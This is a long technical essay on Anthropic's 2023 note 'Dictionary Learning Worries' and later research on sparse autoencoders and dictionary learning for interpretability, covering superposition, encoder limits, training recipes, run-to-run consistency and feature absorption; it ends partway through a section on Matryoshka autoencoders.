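# Anthropic's 2023 Note "Dictionary Learning Worries" and What Later Work Found

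## What the note said and the problem it addressed

"Dictionary Learning Worries" is a short research note by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. It appeared in *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. The team wanted to break a language model's internal state into parts that a person could understand. Its leading candidate was dictionary learning, a family of methods from neuroscience and signal processing. Henighan and Olah asked whether those methods solve quite the right problem, and leaned, with reservations, towards a simpler tool called the sparse autoencoder.

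### Features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activation. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting the vector one neuron at a time often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) cites a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

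Superposition is one proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons. Under this hypothesis, each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in the activation space. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap. Any one neuron would then contribute to many features, which would make it polysemantic. The overlap also means that reading off one feature picks up some interference from others. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), superposition benefits the network only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

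All of this depends on the assumption that features are directions. Elsewhere in the same update, Anthropic called this a common hypothesis that "isn't known to be true".

### The factorisation A = SD

Suppose researchers record *n* activations from a layer with *d* neurons, and suppose the network represents *m* features there. If each activation is a weighted sum of a few feature directions, then the whole record factorises as A = SD:

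| Matrix | Size | What one row holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | *n* × *d* | one recorded activation |
| S | *n* × *m* | the sparse code of that activation: the strength of every feature, nearly all of them zero |
| D, the dictionary | *m* × *d* | the direction of one feature, as a vector of length 1 |

For a single activation *a* with code *s*, this means *a* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₘ*d*ₘ. Under superposition, *m* is larger than *d*.

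Researchers can observe only A. Even if they knew the correct D, they would have *m* unknown strengths and only *d* equations for each activation, so infinitely many codes would fit. For example, three feature directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane (*d* = 2) add up to zero. An activation of length 1 along *d*₁ has the code (1, 0, 0), but (2, 1, 1) gives the same activation, and so does (1 + *t*, *t*, *t*) for any *t*. Only the requirement that the code be sparse singles out (1, 0, 0). Recovering a sparse vector from fewer measurements than unknowns is called compressed sensing. Bricken and colleagues point out that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

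### Two ways of solving it

The idea of describing data by a few active components is much older than its use on language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, traces it to neuroscientists who decomposed natural images in the 1990s and found components that resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Signal-processing researchers worked on the same problem in parallel. The methods that came out of this work, classical dictionary learning, find S and D together by alternating between them. A typical version runs like this:

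1. Start from a guess at D.
2. Hold D fixed. For each activation *a* separately, search for the code *s* that minimises ½‖*a* − *s*D‖² + λ‖*s*‖₁. The first term measures the error in rebuilding *a*. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute strengths times a constant λ, and it pushes most strengths to zero.
3. Hold S fixed. Choose the D that minimises the total error ‖A − SD‖². This is ordinary least squares, with the solution D = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀA when the inverse exists. Then rescale each row of D to length 1.
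4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The penalised search in step 2 is called LASSO, and the update in step 3 is called the method of optimal directions, or MOD. Anthropic's team used essentially these two methods in a companion note from the same month, which proposed defining features by the simplest factorisation of the activations. Other classical methods replace LASSO with a greedy search that adds one feature at a time. All these methods run a new search for every data point, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives as the reason they do not scale to modern language models.

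A sparse autoencoder drops the search. In its place is an encoder, a single formula that turns any activation into a code in one step. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, written here for row vectors, the encoder and decoder are

*s* = ReLU((*a* − *b*₁)W + *b*₂)

*â* = *s*D + *b*₁

where W is a *d* × *m* matrix of weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as *â*, and its weight matrix D is the dictionary. Training adjusts W, D and the offsets all at once, by gradient descent, to make the loss

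‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ‖*s*‖₁

small on average over a large set of activations. The loss contains the same two ingredients as step 2 above. What differs is that one set of weights has to serve every input.

The three directions in the plane illustrate this limitation. Suppose W is the transpose of D and the offsets are zero. For an activation along *d*₁, the encoder computes 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU gives the correct code, (1, 0, 0). If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the encoder computes ½, ½ and −1, and returns (½, ½, 0), which has the right features at half their strength. A search for the sparsest non-negative code would have found (1, 1, 0). No choice of weights and offsets fixes this, because an encoder that is exact whenever two features are active cannot also be exact whenever one is. A sparse autoencoder is therefore a weaker solver than a classical method, so Henighan and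 Olah's preference for it needs an explanation.

### The work behind the note

Their note starts from *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's team studied superposition in very small networks. As Bricken and colleagues summarise it, the paper set out three strategies for dealing with superposition: build models without it, train a model as usual and then use dictionary learning to find its features, or combine the two. Henighan and Olah's "Approach 2" is the second strategy. The team later gave up on the first because, even when they ruled out superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

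In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, tried the second strategy with a sparse autoencoder. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* begins with artificial data, for which the correct features are known. The three drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and called these the true features. Each data point was a sum of about five of them on average, with strengths between 0 and 1, and some features occurred more often than others. The researchers then trained autoencoders on the data alone and compared the learned directions with the true ones.

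For the comparison they used a score called mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. For each true feature *F*ᵍ, they found the learned feature *D*ʲ that pointed most nearly the same way, and took the cosine of the angle between the two. The score is the average of these cosines over all *G* true features:

MMCS = (1/*G*) Σᵍ maxʲ cos(*D*ʲ, *F*ᵍ)

A score of 1 means every true feature has an exact counterpart in the learned dictionary. Each feature has to be matched to its nearest neighbour because an autoencoder can learn the right features in any order. The three researchers acknowledged that the score does not detect redundant copies, so a dictionary that contains every true feature twice scores as well as one that contains each once.

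The autoencoders recovered the true features, to the researchers' "slight surprise". They had thought it quite possible that an autoencoder would reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. This did happen when the L1 penalty was too weak, with low reconstruction error but poor recovery. Recovery was good for penalty coefficients between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. It was nearly complete for dictionaries from one to eight times the true size, though larger dictionaries needed larger penalties.

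It is less clear how hard a test this was. The researchers meant their data to contain correlated features, which are active together more or less often than they would be by chance. But in the discussion under the report, they accepted a reader's point that their procedure correlated only the features' probabilities of being active. Given those probabilities, each feature was active or inactive independently of the others.

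The results were much less clear on a real language model with 31 million parameters. No list of true features exists for such a model, so the researchers looked for indirect signs, such as agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. They reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. On the artificial data, this agreement peaked at the correct size. On the language model, the MMCS between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, and the researchers could not tell whether they had found the right settings. *Minor sparse coding update*, a follow-up by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, covers work from January and February 2023 on a much smaller language model. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, a post by researchers who reproduced the artificial-data experiment, describes the update as promising "at least for extremely small models". Trenton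 Bricken of Anthropic had also reproduced that experiment.

### The text of the note

Anthropic published its update alongside Olah's essay *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), dated 24 May 2023. The team asked readers to treat it like "a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper. In an opening item, Bricken and six co-authors, including Henighan and Olah, wrote that ad hoc experiments had convinced them that superposition had no quick fix, and that they were building the infrastructure for a large, systematic attempt at Approach 2. They had found sparse factorisations that suggested simple hypotheses about what a network was doing, but they were not yet convinced that these were the "fundamental truth" about the network rather than "a convenient lens" that showed some features and hid others.

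"Dictionary Learning Worries", by Henighan and Olah, calls dictionary learning "our top contender" for getting features out of superposition. They say it offers well-established tools for finding the true sparse features, S, if the activations really are described by A = SD. But they see "at least two major ways" in which researchers might want to solve "a subtly different problem".

Bricken and colleagues, including Henighan and Olah, described one such concern in October 2023: classical methods might be "too strong", and recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. The equation relating A, S and D describes a set of recorded vectors, not what the network's later layers do with them. A factorisation can therefore fit the activations very well and still include directions that play no part in the network's computation. This is also true when a sparse autoencoder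 solves the equation, so the argument for using one has to rest on the limits of its encoder, which may keep it from finding some of those directions.

"Dictionary Learning Worries" argues that all these concerns favour the kind of sparse autoencoder that Sharkey and his colleagues had explored over "a full-blown dictionary learning setup". It credits the autoencoder with "only finding true features", but reports no experiment to show that autoencoders have this advantage or that classical methods return false features. The preference was theoretical at this stage. The worries behind it were only about classical dictionary learning, although Bricken and colleagues later used the phrase "dictionary learning" broadly enough to include sparse autoencoders.

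Henighan and Olah saw a significant practical consideration against this preference. In their experience, sparse autoencoders were "more fragile and sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings a researcher has to fix before training, such as the penalty coefficient and the dictionary size. This is probably due in part to how the two methods work. The classical method alternates between two well-behaved problems. The LASSO has no false minima in which a search could get stuck, and least squares has a direct solution, although the alternation as a whole can still settle on a poor dictionary. An autoencoder has to learn its encoder and its dictionary at the same time. Sharkey and his colleagues had a comfortable range of workable penalties on artificial data, but they could identify it only because they had the true features to check against. Henighan and Olah wanted a method with the autoencoder's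 selectivity and the "consistent trainability" of the classical schemes.

The note's last worry is that correlated features "may be more difficult to pull apart". This could seriously hamper the whole effort, but it is not specific to the dictionary learning setup. Changing the solver would not help, because both the classical objective and the autoencoder's loss contain an L1 penalty that can favor merging such features. Suppose two features have directions at right angles and are always active together, each at strength 1. A dictionary that lists them separately has an L1 penalty proportional to 2. A dictionary with one merged direction, halfway between them, reconstructs the same activations perfectly with a single strength of √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is lower. In this extreme case, removing the penalty would not solve the problem either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026),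 a text on the theory of deep learning, states that no method that learns only by reconstructing the data can reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless it makes further assumptions. Features that coincide only some of the time do leave evidence in the data that they are separate, but whether a method uses that evidence depends on the training objective and the size of the dictionary.

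## Should the method be stronger than the model?

Bricken and colleagues argued for a weak method in October 2023. They had tried several classical methods before settling on sparse autoencoders. They chose autoencoders because they scale easily to very large datasets, such as the 8 billion activations used to train theirs, and because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" for the model.

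Exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, and Bricken and colleagues were sure that a neural network does not solve it. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, closely resembles an MLP layer, the part of a language model that applies a linear map, a nonlinearity such as ReLU and a second linear map. They therefore expected the two to be about equally good at recovering features from superposition. If so, an autoencoder should mostly find accessible features, those that the network's later computation can read from its activations.

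The argument from NP-hardness is weaker than it seems, because classical methods don't solve the exact problem either. LASSO replaces it with an easier one, and greedy methods only approximate the solution. The relevant difference is the number of steps, one versus perhaps a hundred, and a deep network lies somewhere in between. The resemblance to an MLP layer was also a better argument for the model Bricken and colleagues studied than for larger ones. Their model had a single layer, so no further ReLU came after the activations they decomposed, while a model with dozens of layers can process its activations many more times.

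They also reported that standard dictionary learning had "significant issues with overfitting", but gave no measurements. An overfitted dictionary fits chance patterns in the sample, which is a separate problem from a method being so strong that it finds real structure in the activations that the model does not use. More data should reduce overfitting, but it would not make a strong method weaker.

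### What a one-step encoder cannot do

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) argued for stronger encoders in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their central theorem concerns *N* features, at most *K* of which are active at once, in activations with *M* dimensions. It assumes that *K* is at least 2, that *M* is at least *K* log(*N*/*K*) but smaller than *N*, and that the feature directions have the restricted isometry property. This property means a sparse code and its activation have nearly the same length, which keeps different sparse codes from producing the same activation.

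Under these conditions, a search can recover the code up to the signs of the strengths. An encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU cannot do this for every code, so it must have an amortisation gap, which is the difference between the code it gives and the best code found by solving for each input separately.

The proof uses *N* codes, each with one active feature, and arranges the encoder's pre-ReLU outputs in an *N* × *N* matrix. These outputs are linear functions of *M*-dimensional activations, so the matrix has rank at most *M*. For the encoder to be exact, each diagonal entry must equal the strength of the active feature, and every other entry must be zero or negative so that the ReLU removes it. The encoder must also be exact when two features are active together, in which case their rows add. A negative off-diagonal entry would then make the output for the other feature too low, so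 all off-diagonal entries must be zero. The matrix therefore has rank *N*, which contradicts the limit of *M* because *N* is larger than *M*.

The earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees in a plane illustrates the difficulty. Let *d*₁ = (1, 0), *d*₂ = (−½, √3/2) and *d*₃ = (−½, −√3/2), with at most two features active and no negative strengths. The code (1, 1, 0) produces the activation (½, √3/2). As before, an encoder that uses the directions themselves as weights halves both strengths. L1 minimisation instead selects the code with the smallest total strength among those that reproduce the activation exactly. These codes have the form (1 + *t*, 1 + *t*, *t*) with *t* ≥ 0, and their total strength, 2 + 3*t*, is smallest at *t* = 0, which gives the correct code. If negative strengths were allowed, L1 minimisation would select (0, 0, −1), which produces the same activation with a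 total absolute strength of 1.

Other weights would fix this case but break another. The weights that read feature 1 exactly depend on which other feature is active:

- With feature 2, the activation is (*s*₁ − *s*₂/2, √3*s*₂/2), and the weights (1, 1/√3) give *s*₁.
- With feature 3, the activation is (*s*₁ − *s*₃/2, −√3*s*₃/2), and the weights (1, −1/√3) give *s*₁.

When features 1 and 3 are active, an encoder with weights (1, 1/√3) computes *s*₁ − *s*₃. If the two features are equally strong, this is zero, and feature 1 disappears from the code. A single ReLU unit has only one set of weights, so it cannot recover the strength of feature 1 in both cases, even with a bias.

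The theorem is a worst-case result about exact recovery. As O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, it is compatible with earlier proofs that a one-step encoder can find the right features for most inputs from a suitable distribution. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses autoencoders with no bias and no L1 penalty, whose encoder and decoder share the same weights. When the true directions form opposite pairs or polygons, using them as the weights is optimal, but interference still shrinks some features and erases others. Exact recovery is guaranteed only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no input has more than one active feature.

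One of their examples uses the same three directions with all three features active. The true code is (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), and the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0). Only part of this error comes from the encoder. The code (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces the same activation, so a search would return that code instead. No method could recover the true code from the activation alone.

### Experiments with known features

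O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, exactly 3 of them active at a time. To score each method, they paired each learned feature with a true one and averaged the correlations between their strengths. A perfect score on this measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), is 1. When the encoders could train on the true codes, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the autoencoder's encoder. When the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary, classical sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than the autoencoder and the MLP, which scored nearly the same. In a larger test of the encoders alone, with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the MLP's lead over the autoencoder grew slightly.

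Some of sparse coding's advantage may have come from the data. O'Neill and colleagues say they drew the strengths from a normal distribution, so about half would be negative, and a ReLU cannot output negative numbers.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of the dictionary separately from the quality of the encoder. They used artificial features with strengths between 0 and 1 and withheld certain combinations from training. Feature 1 appeared in the training data only with features from the first half of the list, and in the test data only with features from the second half. An autoencoder that had learned which features usually go together could therefore fail on the test.

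They compared autoencoders with FISTA, an iterative solver for the LASSO problem, and gave FISTA three different dictionaries: the true one, one from classical dictionary learning and one from a trained autoencoder. The approximate scores, before the number of features becomes very large, were:

| Dictionary | How the method finds the code | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True directions | search for each input | 0.95 or higher |
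| Classical dictionary learning | search for each input | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Sparse autoencoder | the autoencoder's encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | search for each input | 0.15 to 0.4 |

With the true dictionary, the search still scored at least 0.83 on the withheld combinations. But replacing an autoencoder's encoder with a search hardly helped, because most of the autoencoder's directions were wrong. Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the learned dictionary limits performance more than the encoder does. This limits what the amortisation gap can explain, because O'Neill and colleagues' theorem is about the encoder, and in most of these experiments a perfect encoder would have made little difference.

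The one exception was the TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input. Its dictionary was good, but its encoder was weak. With 100 features, a search that used a TopK autoencoder's dictionary scored about 0.87, while TopK autoencoders with their own encoders levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 in a similar test.

Classical dictionary learning also failed when there were many features. Its MCC fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features, possibly because there was too little data. The experiment used 5,000 training samples with 10 active features each, so each of the 10,000 features appeared about five times on average. With 100 features, the classical method did poorly on 100 samples, as one would expect if it overfits, but its score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 when the number of samples increased to 1,000. The autoencoders barely improved with more data, and one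 type got worse.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found a form of overfitting that a large sample did not prevent. They built artificial data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and trained autoencoders with 4,096 learned features on 200 million samples. One type of autoencoder replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, a greedy search that repeatedly picks the best-fitting direction and subtracts its contribution. It reconstructed the data best, but its directions matched the true ones poorly. As they reduced the number of dimensions, which increased the overlap between features, this autoencoder's reconstructions improved but it recovered the features less well. They concluded that the search was exploiting accidental overlaps between directions.

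This is the best support in these experiments for what Bricken and colleagues had reported without figures. However, the fault may lie with matching pursuit and not with strong methods in general. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that matching pursuit does not correct earlier strengths when it adds a new feature, while FISTA adjusts all of them together.

Results on the same benchmark also suggest that a one-step reader can do well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features. The classifiers' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. Each classifier is a linear map with a threshold, much like one unit of an encoder. Weights that worked well therefore existed, and the autoencoders probably fell short because training did not find them.

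None of these artificial datasets can test the original worry directly. Their activations come from a formula and no network uses them, so every feature in the formula counts as a true one, and there is no model whose strength can be compared with the method's.

### Experiments on language models

O'Neill and colleagues trained three kinds of encoder on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. Each encoder learned a dictionary of 16,896 features for the layer's 768-dimensional activations. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o explain 500 features per method, then had a second copy use each explanation to predict where the feature would be active.

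| Encoder | Reconstruction error | L0 | Features never active | Median F1 of explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Search for each input, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

L0 is the average number of features active on one input. For the search, the count excludes features with strengths below 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues took the results to refute the assumption that interpretable features require simple encoders. The MLP result supports their conclusion, though they could not explain why the MLP scored so much higher. The search did no better than the autoencoder, but they had not tuned it properly. In any case, the concern about strong methods was that they might find features the model does not use, and a feature can be easy to explain without playing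 any part in the model's computation.

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind reported a more cautious test in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. Smith kept a trained autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with inference-time optimisation, which searches for each input's code separately. The search adds one feature at a time and readjusts the strengths of those already chosen. Smith considered Anthropic's worry important but thought this procedure was much less vulnerable to it, because the dictionary still comes from an autoencoder.

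The comparison used loss recovered, which measures how much of the model's performance remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. At a given number of active features, the search recovered significantly more than the encoder. A random dictionary did very badly with the same search, so the search's performance depended mostly on the learned directions. The search and the encoder gave similar strengths for strongly active features, but their weak activations were barely correlated. Smith inspected only a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability.

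Later results on larger models are mixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on codes from Google's Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with codes from classical dictionary learning, 94.6% with codes from a TopK autoencoder, and 95.6% with the raw activations. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) tested different encoders on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. Replacing the activations with a TopK autoencoder's reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. Matching pursuit raised it by only 0.041, but 16 rounds of another iterative method raised it by 0.132, so more computation in the encoder did not reliably preserve more of the information the model uses.

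Loss is more relevant to the worry than an interpretability score, because it depends on what the model's later layers do. But it tests only the reconstruction as a whole. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) in the plane add up to the same activation, so they would have the same effect on the loss. A good result therefore shows that the reconstruction keeps information the model uses, but not whether the model uses the individual features in the code.

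### What several layers can read

How the theorem bears on "Dictionary Learning Worries" depends on how a model reads its own activations. If the model has to read each feature in one step, it faces the same limit as the encoder, and a neuron with weights *d*₁ also gets ½ when features 1 and 2 are both at full strength. The encoder's inexact code might then describe what the model works with better than the correct code does, and the amortisation gap would support the preference for a weak method.

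Two steps are enough to remove the limit in the plane. For an activation (*a*₁, *a*₂), the strength of feature 1 is

*s*₁ = ReLU(*a*₁ + |*a*₂|/√3)

for every permitted code. One layer can compute |*a*₂| as ReLU(*a*₂) + ReLU(−*a*₂), and the next can use it to read the feature exactly. For (1, 1, 0), this gives ½ + ½ = 1. If a language model does something similar, it has access to more than a one-step encoder can find, and the gap counts against the note. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out iterative sparse recovery. But a proof of what transformers can do does not show that trained language models work this way.

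A search may be able to recover many more features than a linear reader can. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish features that a layer represents as directions from features that the next layer can access with a linear map. Barin-Pacela and colleagues applied their bound to an example with a million features, 100 of them active at once. A search needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear reader that works for every combination needs about 20,000. They give 4,096 dimensions as typical for a transformer, so such a model could hold many features that only a search would reliably recover.

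A model does not need to handle every combination, however. For randomly chosen directions and no noise, Vompa's bound is that

*d* ≥ (2*k*/ε²) ln(2*m*/δ)

dimensions are enough to keep interference below ε for all *m* features, except with probability δ, when *k* features are active. With a million features, ε = ½ and δ = 1%, this comes to about 15,300 dimensions for 100 active features but only 3,100 for 20. A one-step reader might therefore be quite adequate for a real model, depending on how many features are active at once.

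O'Neill and colleagues answered the "too strong" worry by noting that activations come from many rounds of attention and MLP layers, so a one-step encoder seems "overly restrictive". Their argument is about how the model produces its activations, while the worry was about how later layers read them. Production and reading are probably connected, since training gives a model little reason to produce features that no later layer can use. But activations can also carry structure from the input that the model never uses, and a strong method might pick that up too.

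An experiment on a real model could help settle this. It would need a feature with a specific effect, such as making certain words more likely, and two sets of activations. In the first set, the feature is at full strength, but interference from another feature halves the encoder's reading. In the second set, the feature is active alone at half strength. The encoder gives ½ for both sets, while a search gives 1 for the first and ½ for the second. If the feature's effect on the output is the same in both sets, the model reads the feature much as the encoder does. If the effect is clearly larger in the first set, the later layers recover more than the encoder can, and repeating the measurement after each layer would show how many layers this takes. The researchers would have to subtract any effect the interfering feature has on the same words.

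Features that appear only in the search's dictionary need a different test, which is to add each one to the activations and compare its effect with that of random directions of the same length. If most of them had no more effect than the random directions, the method would be too strong in the sense that Bricken and colleagues feared. None of the papers that argue for stronger methods ran either test.

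## Can sparse autoencoders be trained to separate correlated features?

Henighan and Olah preferred sparse autoencoders but worried that they were fragile to train and that correlated features might be hard to separate. Training has become much more reliable since 2023, but autoencoders still merge and distort correlated features.

### Dead units and how to avoid them

A unit of an autoencoder is one learned feature together with its encoder weights. A unit is dead if its ReLU outputs zero on every input. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent can't improve them. Dead units waste computation and leave the dictionary with fewer usable features than its size suggests.

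Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead units in October 2023 by resampling. At set points during training, they gave each dead unit new weights, aimed at inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. This was not enough for very large autoencoders, where more than half the units could still die, according to the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*.

That issue proposed a replacement called ghost grads. The autoencoder runs a second time using only the dead units, which are those that have been inactive for 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words). An exponential function replaces the ReLU, so every dead unit has a positive output and a gradient. The method scales the units' combined output to half the length of the reconstruction error and adds a loss term that pushes the output towards that error. This moves dead units towards whatever the rest of the dictionary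 is missing. Few or none remained dead, but training took about twice as much computation.

The method did not last long. In its next update, in February, Anthropic reported that a bug had applied ghost grads to every unit at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the loss worse. Ghost grads also made little difference on larger models. By March, after many other changes and bug fixes, the method no longer gave a meaningful improvement.

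The February update also offered an explanation for dead units: the L1 penalty shuts them off before they find a useful direction. The revised recipe in Anthropic's April update fits this explanation. It raised the penalty coefficient λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, which probably gave units time to become useful. The change that the researchers thought most important was to the penalty itself, which became

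λ Σᵢ *s*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

Directions no longer had to have length 1, but the penalty included their length so that the loss could not fall merely because the strengths shrank while the directions grew. Under this recipe, fewer than 1% of units were dead at the end of training, without resampling or ghost grads. The recipe worked with several million features, whereas the 2023 recipe had often produced dead or nearly identical features in large dictionaries.

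In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. Many of the features were abstract, and some responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. However, dead units returned at this scale, making up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which still had nearly 12 million live units.

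Templeton and colleagues also found that the loss fell predictably as they used more computation, so they could use smaller runs to choose the dictionary size and training time with much less trial and error. Researchers still have to choose λ, which controls how sparse the code is, because losses with different penalties are not comparable.

### Different runs, different features

A low loss does not guarantee that two training runs find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. They paired the features of two runs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 both times.

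Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while two runs with 131,072 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a single run misses features researchers would want to know about.

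Agreement was also higher for ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the kind closest to what Henighan and Olah had in mind, than for TopK autoencoders. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to prioritize consistency, reports a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable design choices. But this score is an average similarity, so it can be high even if many individual features fall below Paulo and Belrose's threshold.

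Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 to see which features fail to reappear. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features came back either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable features were active less often and tended to track surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable features' lower frequency. Low overlap between runs may therefore overstate how much of the important structure is unstable.

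More training data also helps, though researchers can easily stop training too early. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched those from the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run at both 5 and 50 million tokens, so it was almost no help in judging whether the features had settled.

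### Absorption

More data did not consistently reduce another fault that Ghosh and colleagues measured, which comes from the sparsity penalty. Besides merging features that always occur together, the penalty can distort features when one of them often occurs alone. For example, an accurate code for the word "short" has two active features, "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". But if the unit for "short" has a direction that combines both features, the "starts with S" unit can switch off for this word while still working for "sun" and "sister". The reconstruction of "short" is still perfect, and the penalty is lower because only one unit is active.

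In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues called this fault "feature absorption". They first produced it with four artificial features and an autoencoder with four units. The autoencoder recovered all four features when they were independent. But when one feature could be active only if another was, the unit for the more general feature did not respond when the specific one was present.

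They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using a task in which the model names the first letter of a word. They trained linear classifiers on the activations to find a direction for each letter, then searched public autoencoders for the units closest to these directions. In one autoencoder, the unit for S had an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. Instead, a unit for "short" activated, whose direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the classifier's S direction, about a fifth of the S unit's. But it activated about five times as strongly as the S unit did on other words, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction.

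The model was using the S component of the "short" unit's direction. Switching off this unit affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other unit, but the effect largely disappeared once the researchers removed that component. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a unit as a detector. A unit for deceptive behaviour, for example, could have similar gaps that its most typical examples would not reveal.

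Changing the sparsity does not remove the problem. In the public autoencoders, letter units at low L0 were usually right when active but missed many words, while those at high L0 caught more words but were also active on wrong ones. A larger dictionary makes absorption worse because it has room for more specific units like the one for "short".

A smaller dictionary creates a different fault, in which one unit mixes correlated features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced this to the reconstruction error. Suppose an autoencoder has a single unit for two features at right angles, each with strength 1. Feature 1 is active on 25% of inputs, and feature 2 is active on a fifth of those and on no others. If the unit points exactly along feature 1, the average squared error is 0.05, because the unit misses feature 2 on 5% of inputs. Mixing in about a quarter as much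 of feature 2 lowers the error to about 0.038 (ignoring the offsets). A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent this, since the mixed unit is active no more often than the correct one. If the features are negatively correlated, the unit picks up a negative amount of feature 2 instead.

In the same experiments, an autoencoder with a unit for each feature learned both features correctly even when they were correlated, provided each could occur alone. But even very large dictionaries seem to miss some of a language model's features, so real autoencoders probably always have fewer units than the model has features. On Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found hedging at every size from 128 to 65,536 units, and much more of it at 4,096 and below.

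### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 65,536 features that contained four smaller ones: the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, and so on. Each had to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss added up their errors:

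Σₘ ‖*a* − *â*ₘ‖²

where *â*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. If "starts with S" is in the smallest dictionary and "short" is only in a larger one, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "short" without the specific unit. Switching off the S unit for this word would then increase the error.

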